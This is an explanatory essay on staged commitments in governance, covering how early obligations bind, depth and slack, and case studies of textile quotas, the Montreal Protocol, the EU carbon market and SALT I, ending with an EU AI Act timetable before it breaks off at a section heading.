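# Staged commitments in AI governance and whether their early obligations bind

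## What a staged commitment is and how to tell whether its early stage binds

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates the sale and use of artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but it required almost nothing new of companies that month. Bans on a short list of practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. Duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the heavier rules for AI used in hiring, policing and similar areas were scheduled for later.

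A staged commitment is an agreement, law or policy whose duties take effect in steps, with the hardest ones last. The duties already in force are its early stage, and those not yet in force are its later stages. Governments write treaties and statutes this way, and several AI companies have written their safety policies this way.

A later stage can start on a calendar date, as in the AI Act, or when a condition is met, such as a test result showing that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The choice affects who can delay the stage. If the trigger is a date, a government that wants more time has to change the law in public. But a condition takes effect only once somebody decides it has been met, so the people who run the test can delay the stage without amending anything.

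Supporters of staging argue that parties who would refuse a full commitment will accept a first stage, and that the first stage makes the second easier. Critics answer that the first stage tends to require only what the parties were already doing, and that the second never comes. Each description probably fits some agreements, so it helps to have a test for which one fits a given agreement.

### Three meanings of "bind"

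An early stage can bind legally, meaning that whoever breaks it breaks the law. Legal force comes in degrees. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of political science research, Simmons (2010) notes that lawyers distinguish "hard" from "soft" law by its wording. "Must" creates a stricter obligation than "should", and one treaty can contain both. A state also has no obligations under a treaty until it ratifies it.

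People may instead mean that the early stage leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done. Or they may mean that it makes the later stages harder to escape, perhaps by creating an inspectorate, a public record, or an industry that profits from tighter rules. An early stage's follow-on effect is any change it makes to how difficult or likely later stages are. This effect can be negative, for example if a weak first stage uses up the political pressure that would have produced a strong one.

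Any of these can occur without the other two. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, gives Russia's greenhouse gas target under the Kyoto Protocol as an example of legal force alone. The target used 1990 as its reference year, before the collapse of the Soviet economy reduced emissions. Simmons gives an example of changed conduct alone, pointing out that governments that never ratified a treaty may still adopt its norms. They have no duty to do so and can stop when they like.

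The third sense is harder to isolate, but a voluntary reporting scheme is close to a pure example. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai, whose theory Simmons summarises, holds that even international bodies with no power to punish can publish information about a government's record, which voters who care can then use against it at an election. Such a scheme may make a later retreat harder even if, at first, it has no legal force and does not change the conduct it reports on.

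### What a good compliance record shows

The obvious evidence that a commitment binds is that the parties keep it. In the early 1990s, a group of international lawyers and political scientists, whom their critics called the managerial school, observed that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment seems to have little to do with it. They concluded that future regulation could rely on consultation and technical help instead of punishment.

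Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the observation but disagreed with the conclusion drawn from it. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen orchestra concerts in her own district, where rehearsal time is down by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

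The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues proposed depth, the extent to which a treaty requires states "to depart from what they would have ...". A party's baseline is what it would have done without the commitment. States can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no depth without changing what they do. Downs and colleagues argued that most arms and environmental agreements they examined were shallow in this sense, including the early US-Soviet missile agreements and the first version of the ozone treaty.

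The same argument applies to agreements that tighten over time. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of punishment to hold, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent, so it would be a mistake to apply them to another field. More generally, though, penalties that were ample for the first stage of an agreement may be far too weak for the third, and full compliance in the first stage would not reveal this.

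Downs and colleagues thought the history of trade fitted their argument. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the early 1990s, they also ended the losing side's power to veto a ruling and made approval for retaliation automatic unless every member objects.

Two years later, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reported a more systematic test, using the texts of fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Five had wording too vague to classify. Only ten named a specific sanction or procedure, a fine, or enforcement in domestic courts. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and enforcement, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

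Under textbook assumptions, a correlation of 0.74 across fifty agreements has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.84, so some positive relationship very likely exists within this set. The scoring is a bigger problem than chance. Only ten agreements are at the strict end, so a few debatable scores could change the result a good deal. Downs's measure of depth, which he called "admittedly crude", was the change in behaviour since signing, so each treaty got credit for everything that happened afterwards, whatever the cause.

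The correlation also doesn't establish cause. It could be high because states attach penalties to the treaties that require the most of them, or because penalties make states change more. Anyone designing a staged agreement would want to know which is true. The correlation is consistent with deep commitments and enforcement going together, but it doesn't show that adding penalties to a shallow agreement would make it deeper.

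### Ambiguity, incapacity and partial compliance

In making the managerial case, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that no one can measure how well states keep their promises in general. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They proposed assuming that states tend to comply, because the assumption is useful and reasons support it. Officials have little time to reconsider whether to keep every obligation, so they follow the existing rule. Bureaucracies also operate by rules. And negotiation is partly a process of learning, in which governments "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests".

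On this view, most breaches are not calculated. They happen because treaty language is ambiguous, a government lacks the staff and money to carry out its duties, or social and economic conditions change faster than the treaty allowed for. The remedies are clearer text, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

Chayes and Chayes cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which keeping a commitment had become seriously inconvenient. The number may be low because governments gradually adapt to their commitments, or because they rarely make commitments that could become inconvenient.

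Downs replied that ambiguity and incapacity are partly chosen. Negotiators leave a term vague when they cannot agree on it but still want a signed agreement, and governments decide how many inspectors to hire. Parties often leave a vague term unclarified even after it causes trouble, which suggests that the vagueness is not just an accident.

Oil pollution from tankers shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Owners disliked the cost, but almost all complied. Managerial writers credit the design of the rule, since an inspector can see a tank but not a discharge at night. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, since a port could detain a ship without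 the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two changes were made together, and probably neither would have worked without the other.

Meyer criticizes the reliance on compliance by distinguishing it from effectiveness. Compliance means that conduct meets the legal standard, whereas effectiveness means that the law changed the conduct. Downs and his colleagues had warned that compliance can be high while effectiveness is low, and Meyer adds that the reverse also happens. A government may join a human rights treaty knowing that it will fall short, but still improve under the pressure that follows. Someone who counts only breaches would record a failure. A broken commitment may therefore have changed its parties' conduct more than one they fully kept, and the only way to find out is to compare what they did with what they would have done without the commitment.

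### Depth and slack in numbers

For a commitment that sets an upper limit on something, the comparison is a subtraction:

depth = the larger of 0 and (baseline − limit)

slack = the larger of 0 and (limit − baseline)

Slack is the amount by which a limit exceeds what a party would have done anyway, measured in whatever the limit counts, such as tonnes of a pollutant, missiles, or computing power. For a minimum, such as a required level of spending on safety, slack is the amount by which the party would have exceeded the minimum anyway.

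Suppose the first stage of an agreement caps a party at 100 when it would have reached only 80 anyway. The depth is 0 and the slack is 20, so the party complies fully without cutting anything. Some years later, the second stage lowers the cap to 60, but the party's baseline has grown to 150, so the depth is 90. If the party comes down only to 90, it breaches the cap by 30 but still cuts 60 from its baseline. The example illustrates Meyer's point, because the party cuts more when it breaches the second cap than when it complies with the first.

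The baseline is always the difficult number, because nobody observes it. Downs and colleagues suggested two rough estimates: the level at the time of signing, or the trend before signing carried forward. These can give very different answers. If the party in the example stood at 80 when it signed, the first method gives the later cap of 60 a depth of 20, and the second, with a trend that leads to 150, gives 90. The first method can also overstate depth. If the party was going to fall to 50 anyway because a cheaper technology had come along, a cap of 60 has no depth, yet measuring from the level at signing would attribute a cut of 30 to the agreement.

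Parties know this when they negotiate, and they have good reason to prefer a measure on which they already do well. Meyer recounts that during talks on acid rain, the United States argued for a standard of "best available technology", much of which it had already installed. Percentage cuts from the date of the talks would have cost it considerably more, because it had already made its cheapest reductions.

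A party relabels when it presents something it had already done or planned as the fulfilment of a new commitment. This need not involve a lie. The action is real and may well be good, but the commitment did not cause it. Relabelling can still have some value, because a party may find it harder to abandon a practice it has put in writing. That would be a follow-on effect, though, and anyone who claims it should give separate evidence for it.

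### How a later stage can matter before it arrives

A first stage with a depth of zero can still change what a party does today if it changes what the party expects. Suppose the early cap in the example expires on the day the later one is due, whether or not the later one takes effect. Capacity takes years to build, so the party has to decide now whether to prepare for 150 units or for 60. Each of the 90 extra units costs 6 to build and will earn 10 if the later cap doesn't take effect, but nothing if it does.

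Let *p* be the chance that the cap arrives. Expected earnings on each unit are 10 × (1 − *p*), and building is profitable if they exceed 6, which happens when *p* is below 0.4. The party builds if *p* is 0.2, since expected earnings are 8, but not if *p* is 0.6, since they are 4. An early stage that raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.6 would prevent the construction of 90 units, even though that stage itself limits nothing.

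The decision also affects how hard the party will fight the later stage. If it has built the 90 units, the cap costs it 900 in lost earnings, since it cannot get the construction money back. If it never built them, the cap costs it only the profit it might have made, 4 a unit or 360 in all. A party that built because it doubted the cap will therefore fight it much harder than one that believed in the cap and held back, and that resistance makes the cap less likely to take effect. Under the same text, whether the cap takes effect can depend on what people believed at the start.

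Expecting a later stage can also encourage parties to expand first instead of holding back. Suppose the later stage requires each party to cut 60 per cent from its level in some future year. A party at 80 that year will be allowed 32, while one that has raised its level to 150 will be allowed 60. The more firmly both parties believe the later stage will happen, the stronger their incentive to raise their levels before it. Rules that exempt existing capacity from a future limit create the same incentive.

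### Small first steps and trust

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, made the theoretical case for starting small in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), before the debate over compliance began. Two parties who would both gain from a large exchange may refuse it because whoever moves first can lose everything. If they divide the exchange into many small parts, each can test the other's good faith at little risk, and neither wants to end the series for one small gain.

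The economist Joel Watson modeled a version of this formally in *Starting Small and Commitment*. Each of two partners knows whether it is trustworthy itself but not whether the other is. They jointly set how the stakes change over time, and at every point each can cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, the stakes start low and grow. An untrustworthy partner does better by taking a small gain now than by waiting, so it reveals itself while the damage is small, and trustworthy pairs continue to higher stakes. Two trustworthy partners can reach full cooperation however pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

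Watson gives the example of arms reduction, where countries rarely make one huge agreement because it would be a disaster for whichever side kept it while the other cheated. Rauch and Watson (1999) observed in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* that buyers similarly give a new supplier in a developing country a trial order before a large one. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* provides some experimental support. In its online experiments, one group played every round for equal stakes, while three groups began with small stakes and raised them at different speeds. The players who had to do the trusting earned more in the groups that began small.

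But even a small first stage has to give an untrustworthy party something to gain by cheating. In Watson's model, the early rounds are informative because they do. If the first stage of an agreement has a depth of zero, it requires nothing the parties wouldn't do anyway, so trustworthy and untrustworthy parties both comply and neither side learns anything about the other. Many staged agreements are justified by the argument for starting small, but their first stages are shallow rather than small.

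The people Downs calls transformationalists make a separate argument for starting shallow. They want early obligations to be soft and membership to be as wide as possible, because they expect that taking part in the talks will itself change what governments want. In their view, harsh enforcement would keep reluctant states out of talks that might have persuaded them.

Downs re-examined the same fifty environmental agreements and found fourteen that followed this plan and seven that began with a small group and strong enforcement, then admitted others later. On his depth scale, the median agreement among the seven was 53 per cent deeper than the median among the fourteen, and the gap remained significant after he allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing. The seven increased their membership by an average of 308 per cent, so their strictness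 did not deter every potential member.

Twenty-one agreements rated on a crude scale are limited evidence. The states that form a small, strict agreement are presumably the most willing, and might have changed a good deal without it. Still, the pattern gives some reason to doubt that starting with weak obligations and hoping for more later works well. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, which covers more than 200 global environmental treaties, partly supports this. It finds that specific obligations reduced the number of countries that joined, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. If that holds elsewhere, negotiators who soften the first stage to attract members could still include monitoring and enforcement.

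### Duties left to successors

Time inconsistency is a reason to doubt that trust will accumulate. As Simmons describes it, a government may find it rational to make a promise today and rational to break it tomorrow, even though its goal hasn't changed. In a well-known 1977 example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then pays for the defences. The 90 units in the earlier example play the same role as these houses.

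A staged commitment is especially exposed to this. The people who sign it get credit immediately, while the burdens come years later and often fall on someone else. Simmons distinguishes two ways a commitment can become believable. Joining can be so burdensome that an insincere government would refuse, which reveals who is serious, or breaking the commitment can have consequences severe enough to give even an insincere government a reason to comply. Staging deliberately makes joining less burdensome to attract signatures, so it gives up most of the first method and has to rely on the second.

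It is unclear whether breaching a commitment has serious consequences. In survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz, people were more likely to oppose a policy once they learned that it violated international law. Simmons reads this as evidence that legal commitments matter more to the public, but warns that such opinions do not easily turn into votes. Politicians may also have wanted a way out from the start. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders kept penalties weak in the older trade regime for this reason. They set them high enough to discourage constant cheating, but low enough that they could cheat in a recession, when protection would help them most politically.

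Some governments, however, sign because they distrust their successors. Meyer describes research on new democracies that join international agreements to press later governments into policies the founders favoured. Those later governments often comply badly, but they follow the policies more closely than they would have without an agreement. For human rights treaties, the effect seems to depend on independent courts and organised groups at home that can invoke the treaty. A later duty is much less likely to be met if nobody can invoke it.

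The two bodies of theory disagree less than they seem to, because the processes they describe can occur in the same agreement. In Watson's model, information improves between the stages and the partners stay the same, while in the time-inconsistency argument, incentives get worse and an election may replace one of the partners. The theory suggests looking at whether the early stage contained a real temptation that the parties resisted, and at what they built while they waited.

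### Five questions for every case

1. **What was the baseline?** The best evidence is a plan, budget or practice that existed before the commitment. Where the baseline is uncertain, a range is more honest than a single figure, and a limit that has depth only under the highest estimate deserves suspicion.

2. **Who can check?** A party that reports on itself offers weaker evidence than an inspector with access. Much depends on whether the duty concerns something an outsider can see at all, as the tanker owners discovered.

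3. **What does a breach cost?** The relevant comparison is with what the party would gain from breaking the duty. In an example from Downs, a penalty that deters a violation worth two million dollars will not deter one worth twenty million. Costs outside the text count too, such as a withheld loan, retaliation in another field, or the loss of customers.

4. **Who can move the trigger?** For a date, this means whoever can amend or postpone it, and how publicly they must do so. For a condition, it means whoever designs the test, runs it and reads the result. The answer matters most when that person also bears the cost of the later stage.

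5. **What does the early stage do to the later ones?** It may create inspectors, data and firms with an interest in going further. It may also give opponents time to build the very capacity that makes the later stage expensive. Postponements belong here as well, since each one gives every party a reason to lower its estimate of *p* and invest accordingly.

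## Four earlier agreements that came in stages

The five questions are easier to answer for agreements whose outcomes are known. Of the four below, one ended import quotas, one phased out a family of chemicals, one put a price on carbon dioxide, and one limited nuclear missiles. Each began with a stage that required little of at least some major parties, and three reached later stages that required a lot.

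### Textile quotas, 1995 to 2005

For decades, rich countries protected their clothing makers with quotas on imports from poorer countries. The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, which took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 1 January 1995, gave importing countries ten years to end the quotas. At each step, they had to "integrate" some products, which meant applying ordinary trade rules to them and dropping any quota. The steps covered 16 per cent of import volume in 1995, 17 per cent in 1998, 18 per cent in 2002 and the remaining 49 per cent in 2005.

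The weakness was how the WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* set the base for these percentages. It used the volume a country had imported in 1990 of every product on an annexed list, including many products that had no quota. Each early step had to include products from each of four groups (yarns, fabrics, made-up articles such as bed linen, and clothing), but the importing government chose which ones. Suppose a country imported 100 units of the listed products in 1990, 40 of them free of quotas. It could complete the first two steps, 33 units in all, without removing any quotas.

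The United States came close to doing this. SUNS (1997), a trade newsletter, reported that the American plans for the first two steps met the technical requirement, but that the restricted goods in them made up only 1.3 per cent of 1990 import volume. In 1996 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Textile Trade* that 67 per cent of the textile and clothing products under quota in 1990 would not be integrated until the final step, which importers and retailers called "the cliff". For clothing alone, the figure was 89 per cent.

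This was relabelling on a large scale, but the early stage did require some substantive change elsewhere. According to the International Trade Administration's *WTO Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* (2022), the remaining quotas had to grow faster during the transition. A quota that had been growing by 6 per cent a year had to grow by about 7 per cent a year in the first step, 8.7 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third. Over ten years, it would reach 2.3 times its starting size instead of 1.8 times. The formula did least for the exporters whose quotas were already the tightest, since a quota that had been growing by 1 per cent a year would expand by only about 16 per cent over the decade, instead of 10 per cent.

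The last step took place on 1 January 2005, although the first two had given reason to doubt that it would. The one large exception was Chinese clothing. Imports from China rose so quickly that the European Union and the United States negotiated new limits within the year, using a special safeguard that China had accepted when it joined the WTO. The European limits ended in 2007 and the American ones in 2008.

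The early steps probably contributed little to this. The agreement set an end date and ruled out any extension. It was also part of a wider bargain in which the exporting countries had accepted new rules on patents and services. A government that kept its quotas without the consent of the countries they hurt would have faced a WTO ruling and authorised retaliation. Leaving most of the adjustment to the end made the last step more painful for domestic producers but gave them no way to block it.

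### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and electronics, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs. The original text, which the Official Journal of the European Communities published as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), froze each developed country's use of the five main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989. It then required use to be 20 per cent below that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent below it from July 1998.

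By choosing 1986 as the baseline, the negotiators mostly avoided giving countries an incentive to expand before the limit arrived, since no country could raise its level in a year that had passed. They were less careful with developing countries, which had ten extra years to comply. The baseline for those countries would be the lower of their average use in 1995 to 1997 and 0.3 kilograms per person. Between 1986 and 1994, use of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, rose by 95 per cent in China and 193 per cent in India, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Most of the increase presumably came from people buying refrigerators, but the rule gave the two governments little reason to slow it.

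Part of the baseline is clear. The United States had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway had taken similar steps. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that for some countries, including the United States, further cuts were worth making even if no other country did the same.

In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested whether a treaty was needed to explain the cuts of the late 1980s. Every country benefits when one country protects the ozone layer, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Economic theory predicts that countries acting separately will still do some of it, and that their contributions will rise almost linearly with national income. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern after allowing for differences such as political freedom. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with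 each country acting in its own interest, given what the others did. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

The result depends heavily on the data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, pointed out that most of the emissions figures were estimates filling gaps in the record. These estimates overstated the cuts, and the estimation method seems to have created the link with income. When Wagner used the figures that countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme, the straight-line relationship failed the test. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time were working from the estimates. That may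 justify using them to model how governments decided, but it does little to show how far countries actually cut emissions. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

The first targets probably required little change from the United States, but the best-known statistical evidence that the treaty merely recorded voluntary cuts is weak. Even if the cuts were consistent with countries' self-interest, that would not show that countries would have made them without the negotiations.

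The treaty also changed what companies worked on. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of fourteen molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Few appeared before 1987. Afterwards, patents increased by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent, compared with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. A second method of building the comparison group gave increases of 135 and 180 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

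Dugoua found that patents rose gradually over several years after the signing. If industry had already had substitutes and was waiting to reveal them, as some writers say, there should have been a burst of patents straight away. Molecules with no use in consumer goods showed a similar rise, so pressure from shoppers is unlikely to be the main cause. The science itself is harder to rule out as a cause. Researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and tied it to CFCs in 1988, and companies might have expected national bans even without a treaty.

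If Dugoua is right, the modest first stage made the next one cheaper. Companies could make the early cuts by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully, but ending their use in refrigeration and air conditioning required new molecules. The 1987 targets gave companies a reason to develop these, which made it easier for governments to agree in 1990 and 1992 to a complete phase-out, with a final date of the end of 1995 for developed countries.

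The rules also made tightening easy. A two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change would bind every party after six months. The 50 per cent cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, with two-thirds of total consumption, voted to stop it. The OECD notes that in practice the parties made these changes by consensus.

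Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and, later, products that contained them. They also had to consider banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. South Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, but such a ban could have hurt its electronics exports, which were worth $13.5 billion in 1989. It joined in 1992. A year later, the parties decided against the ban because inspectors often couldn't tell from the finished goods whether CFCs had been used. The threat of a ban may have influenced South Korea even though the ban never took effect.

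South Korea had other reasons to join, including technical help and the ten-year delay. For India and China, money mattered more. Few developing countries joined before 1990, when richer members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, and $80 million more to cover India and China. The OECD thinks the fund's effects cannot be separated from those of the trade rules.

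By 1994, use of CFCs and halons had fallen by 88 per cent from its 1986 level in the European Union, by 85 per cent in Japan and to about zero in the United States. The original treaty required developed countries to cut CFCs by only 20 per cent at that point. Research that the OECD summarises suggests how much the later stages mattered: skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions, double under the 1987 terms, and peak at about 10 per cent above normal around 2060 under the 1992 terms.

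Countries have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in decades (WMO, 2026), while The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes the large 2026 hole partly to unusual winds around the pole. Scientists still expect the ozone hole to recover by the 2070s.

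### The first phase of the EU carbon market, 2005 to 2007

The EU Emissions Trading System requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments fix the number of permits, and companies can trade them. In the first phase, a three-year trial, the fine was €40 for each tonne emitted without a permit. Each government proposed its own total number of permits, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could reduce it.

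The governments had to set these totals before anyone had collected emissions figures for the installations that the scheme would cover. Officials therefore asked the companies, which knew that their free permits would depend on their answers. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) describes the data collection as rushed and largely voluntary, though officials checked the answers where they could.

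Companies began trading before anyone knew whether permits were scarce. On Monday 24 April 2006, a permit cost €29.20. The next day, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their 2005 emissions were 7 and 15 per cent below the permits they had issued, and other countries soon reported surpluses as well. By Friday, the price was €13.35. The full figures for 2005 showed 2,088 million tonnes of permits and 2,007 million tonnes of emissions. Countries differed widely, with Lithuania issuing about twice as many permits as it needed while British emissions exceeded the country's permits by almost 18 per cent. Companies couldn't keep spare first-phase permits for use after 2007, so the price fell to a few cents by the end of that year.

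Ellerman and Buchner point out that a surplus of permits can appear because companies cut their emissions, so the surplus alone doesn't show that the first phase did nothing. A factory that cuts emissions to sell its permits looks the same in the data as one that received too many. To tell the two apart, Ellerman and Buchner estimated what emissions would have been without the scheme. They started with the companies' figures for around 2002 and assumed growth of 1 to 2 per cent a year, based on economic output and recent trends in carbon use. That put the 2005 baseline at 2,140 to 2,210 million tonnes, so the cut would have been about 130 to 200 million tonnes.

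The companies' figures were probably too high, which would make the cut look larger than it was. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that the error would have to be about 5 per cent in western Europe and 12 per cent in the east for there to have been no cut. They thought errors that large were unlikely. Their final estimate was a reduction of between 50 and 200 million tonnes, alongside as many as 100 million surplus permits. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used a different statistical model for all three years and also found both over-allocation and real cuts.

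The depth of the limit is uncertain too. If emissions without the limit would have been 2,140 million tonnes, the limit of 2,088 million had a depth of 52 million. If companies had exaggerated by the percentages above, the baseline was about 2,014 million, and the limit had slack of 74 million. Even a limit with slack could have reduced emissions in 2005, because companies responded to the permit price, which was high while traders believed permits were scarce.

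The monitoring system probably mattered more than the first year's cuts. By October 2006, the EU had verified emissions for about 10,000 installations in 23 countries. The first figures arrived just in time for the second phase, since governments' plans for 2008 to 2012 were due by the end of June 2006, as NS Energy reported. The Commission could compare those plans with measured emissions, and it cut the second-phase total to about 6.5 per cent below the 2005 level.

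The expiry of first-phase permits also helped, because the surplus ended with the trial. Companies were allowed to keep spare permits from the second phase, so when the recession of 2008 and 2009 reduced emissions, the resulting surplus held prices down for years. But governments tightened the scheme. In 2013, a single EU limit replaced the national ones and began to fall by 1.74 per cent a year, and the annual reduction has since risen above 4 per cent.

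### Missile launchers and the SALT I agreement

On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks known as SALT I. It was to last five years while they negotiated something broader. The official account that The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces calls it "a holding action".

The agreement limited launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. But both could add submarine tubes if they dismantled older launchers to make room. The United States could go from 656 tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950.

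The freeze on silos did not require the United States to change its plans. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that month, acknowledges that the country had no plans to build more land-based launchers. The notes present the agreement as a way to halt Soviet building, but also concede that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more either. They were written to defend the agreement, so these admissions are more convincing than the claims of success around them.

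The United States was instead putting more warheads on its missiles. These were multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which a single missile can send to different targets. According to the same notes, the programme would take the Minuteman missile force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100. It required no new silos, because 550 missiles with three warheads each and 450 with one make 2,100.

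Once an agreement fixes the number of launchers, a government that wants more warheads has to put more on each launcher, and it can use money it might have spent on silos to do so. The Soviet Union followed the United States in doing this in the mid-1970s, and its larger missiles had room for more warheads. Competition moved to the number of warheads on each launcher, which SALT I had not limited. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* says that the continuing growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of SALT I and its successor.

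The two sides had practical reasons to limit launchers. They relied on satellites to check each other, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes, and a satellite can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. The talks, which should have begun in 1968, also started about a year late. In the meantime the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and then had little reason to give up its lead. Proposals to limit AI computing power often use arms control as a model, and they face the same choice between limiting what inspectors can count and limiting what matters.

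The parties to the Montreal Protocol had a similar problem. Manufacturers replaced some CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and with HFCs, which don't deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The treaty had a procedure for adding chemicals, though, and governments used it for HCFCs in 1992 and HFCs in 2016. SALT I had no comparable procedure, so any limit on MIRVs needed a new agreement between the two rivals.

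The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the outline of SALT II in 1974. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives its main limits as 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, of which no more than 1,320 could carry MIRVs. When the two countries signed the treaty in 1979, the United States declared 1,046 MIRVed launchers and the Soviet Union 752, so they were still 274 and 568 below the second limit. The US Senate never voted on the treaty. The two countries did not agree to reduce their long-range warheads until 1991.

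The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the Interim Agreement with preparing the way for later reductions. That may be right, since both sides had accepted satellite inspection and promised not to interfere with it. But the 1991 treaty came nineteen years later, after the Soviet government had changed its whole foreign policy.

### Why some later stages arrived

How much a first stage requires seems to be a poor guide to what follows. The American plan for the first two textile steps removed almost no quotas, yet the quotas still ended. SALT I required equally little of the United States on land-based missiles, and the next limit was also loose.

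The default outcome made a difference. Textile quotas would end unless the exporting countries agreed to keep them, and the deeper CFC cut would apply unless a large majority stopped it. The Interim Agreement would expire if nobody acted. The carbon market was in between, because its second phase had a fixed starting date but governments still had to decide how strict it would be.

In two cases, the early stage seems to have made later limits easier to tighten. The ozone treaty encouraged research that made deeper cuts cheaper, and the carbon market produced the measurements that officials needed to set a tighter limit. Neither effect required a demanding first target, but companies had to take the rules seriously enough to look for new chemicals or install meters.

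The three agreements that went further also had penalties from the beginning, such as trade bans, fines or authorised retaliation. Their first targets were easy for many parties, but the agreements were not soft in the way Downs's transformationalists recommend. By contrast, if either superpower had broken SALT I, the other could only have complained or built more missiles.

Four agreements are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and the ozone negotiators were also lucky. Many American industries replaced CFCs faster and at lower cost than anyone had predicted, after insisting that the change would be slow and expensive.

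## The EU AI Act: duties in force and duties postponed

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act requires little more than transparency from providers of chatbots and makers of synthetic media. Developers of general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties. An amendment in July 2026 postponed two of the Act's starting dates.

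| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission powers to investigate and fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Labels for chatbots and synthetic media | 2 August 2026 | No change, except that systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
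| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### How the high-risk deadline moved

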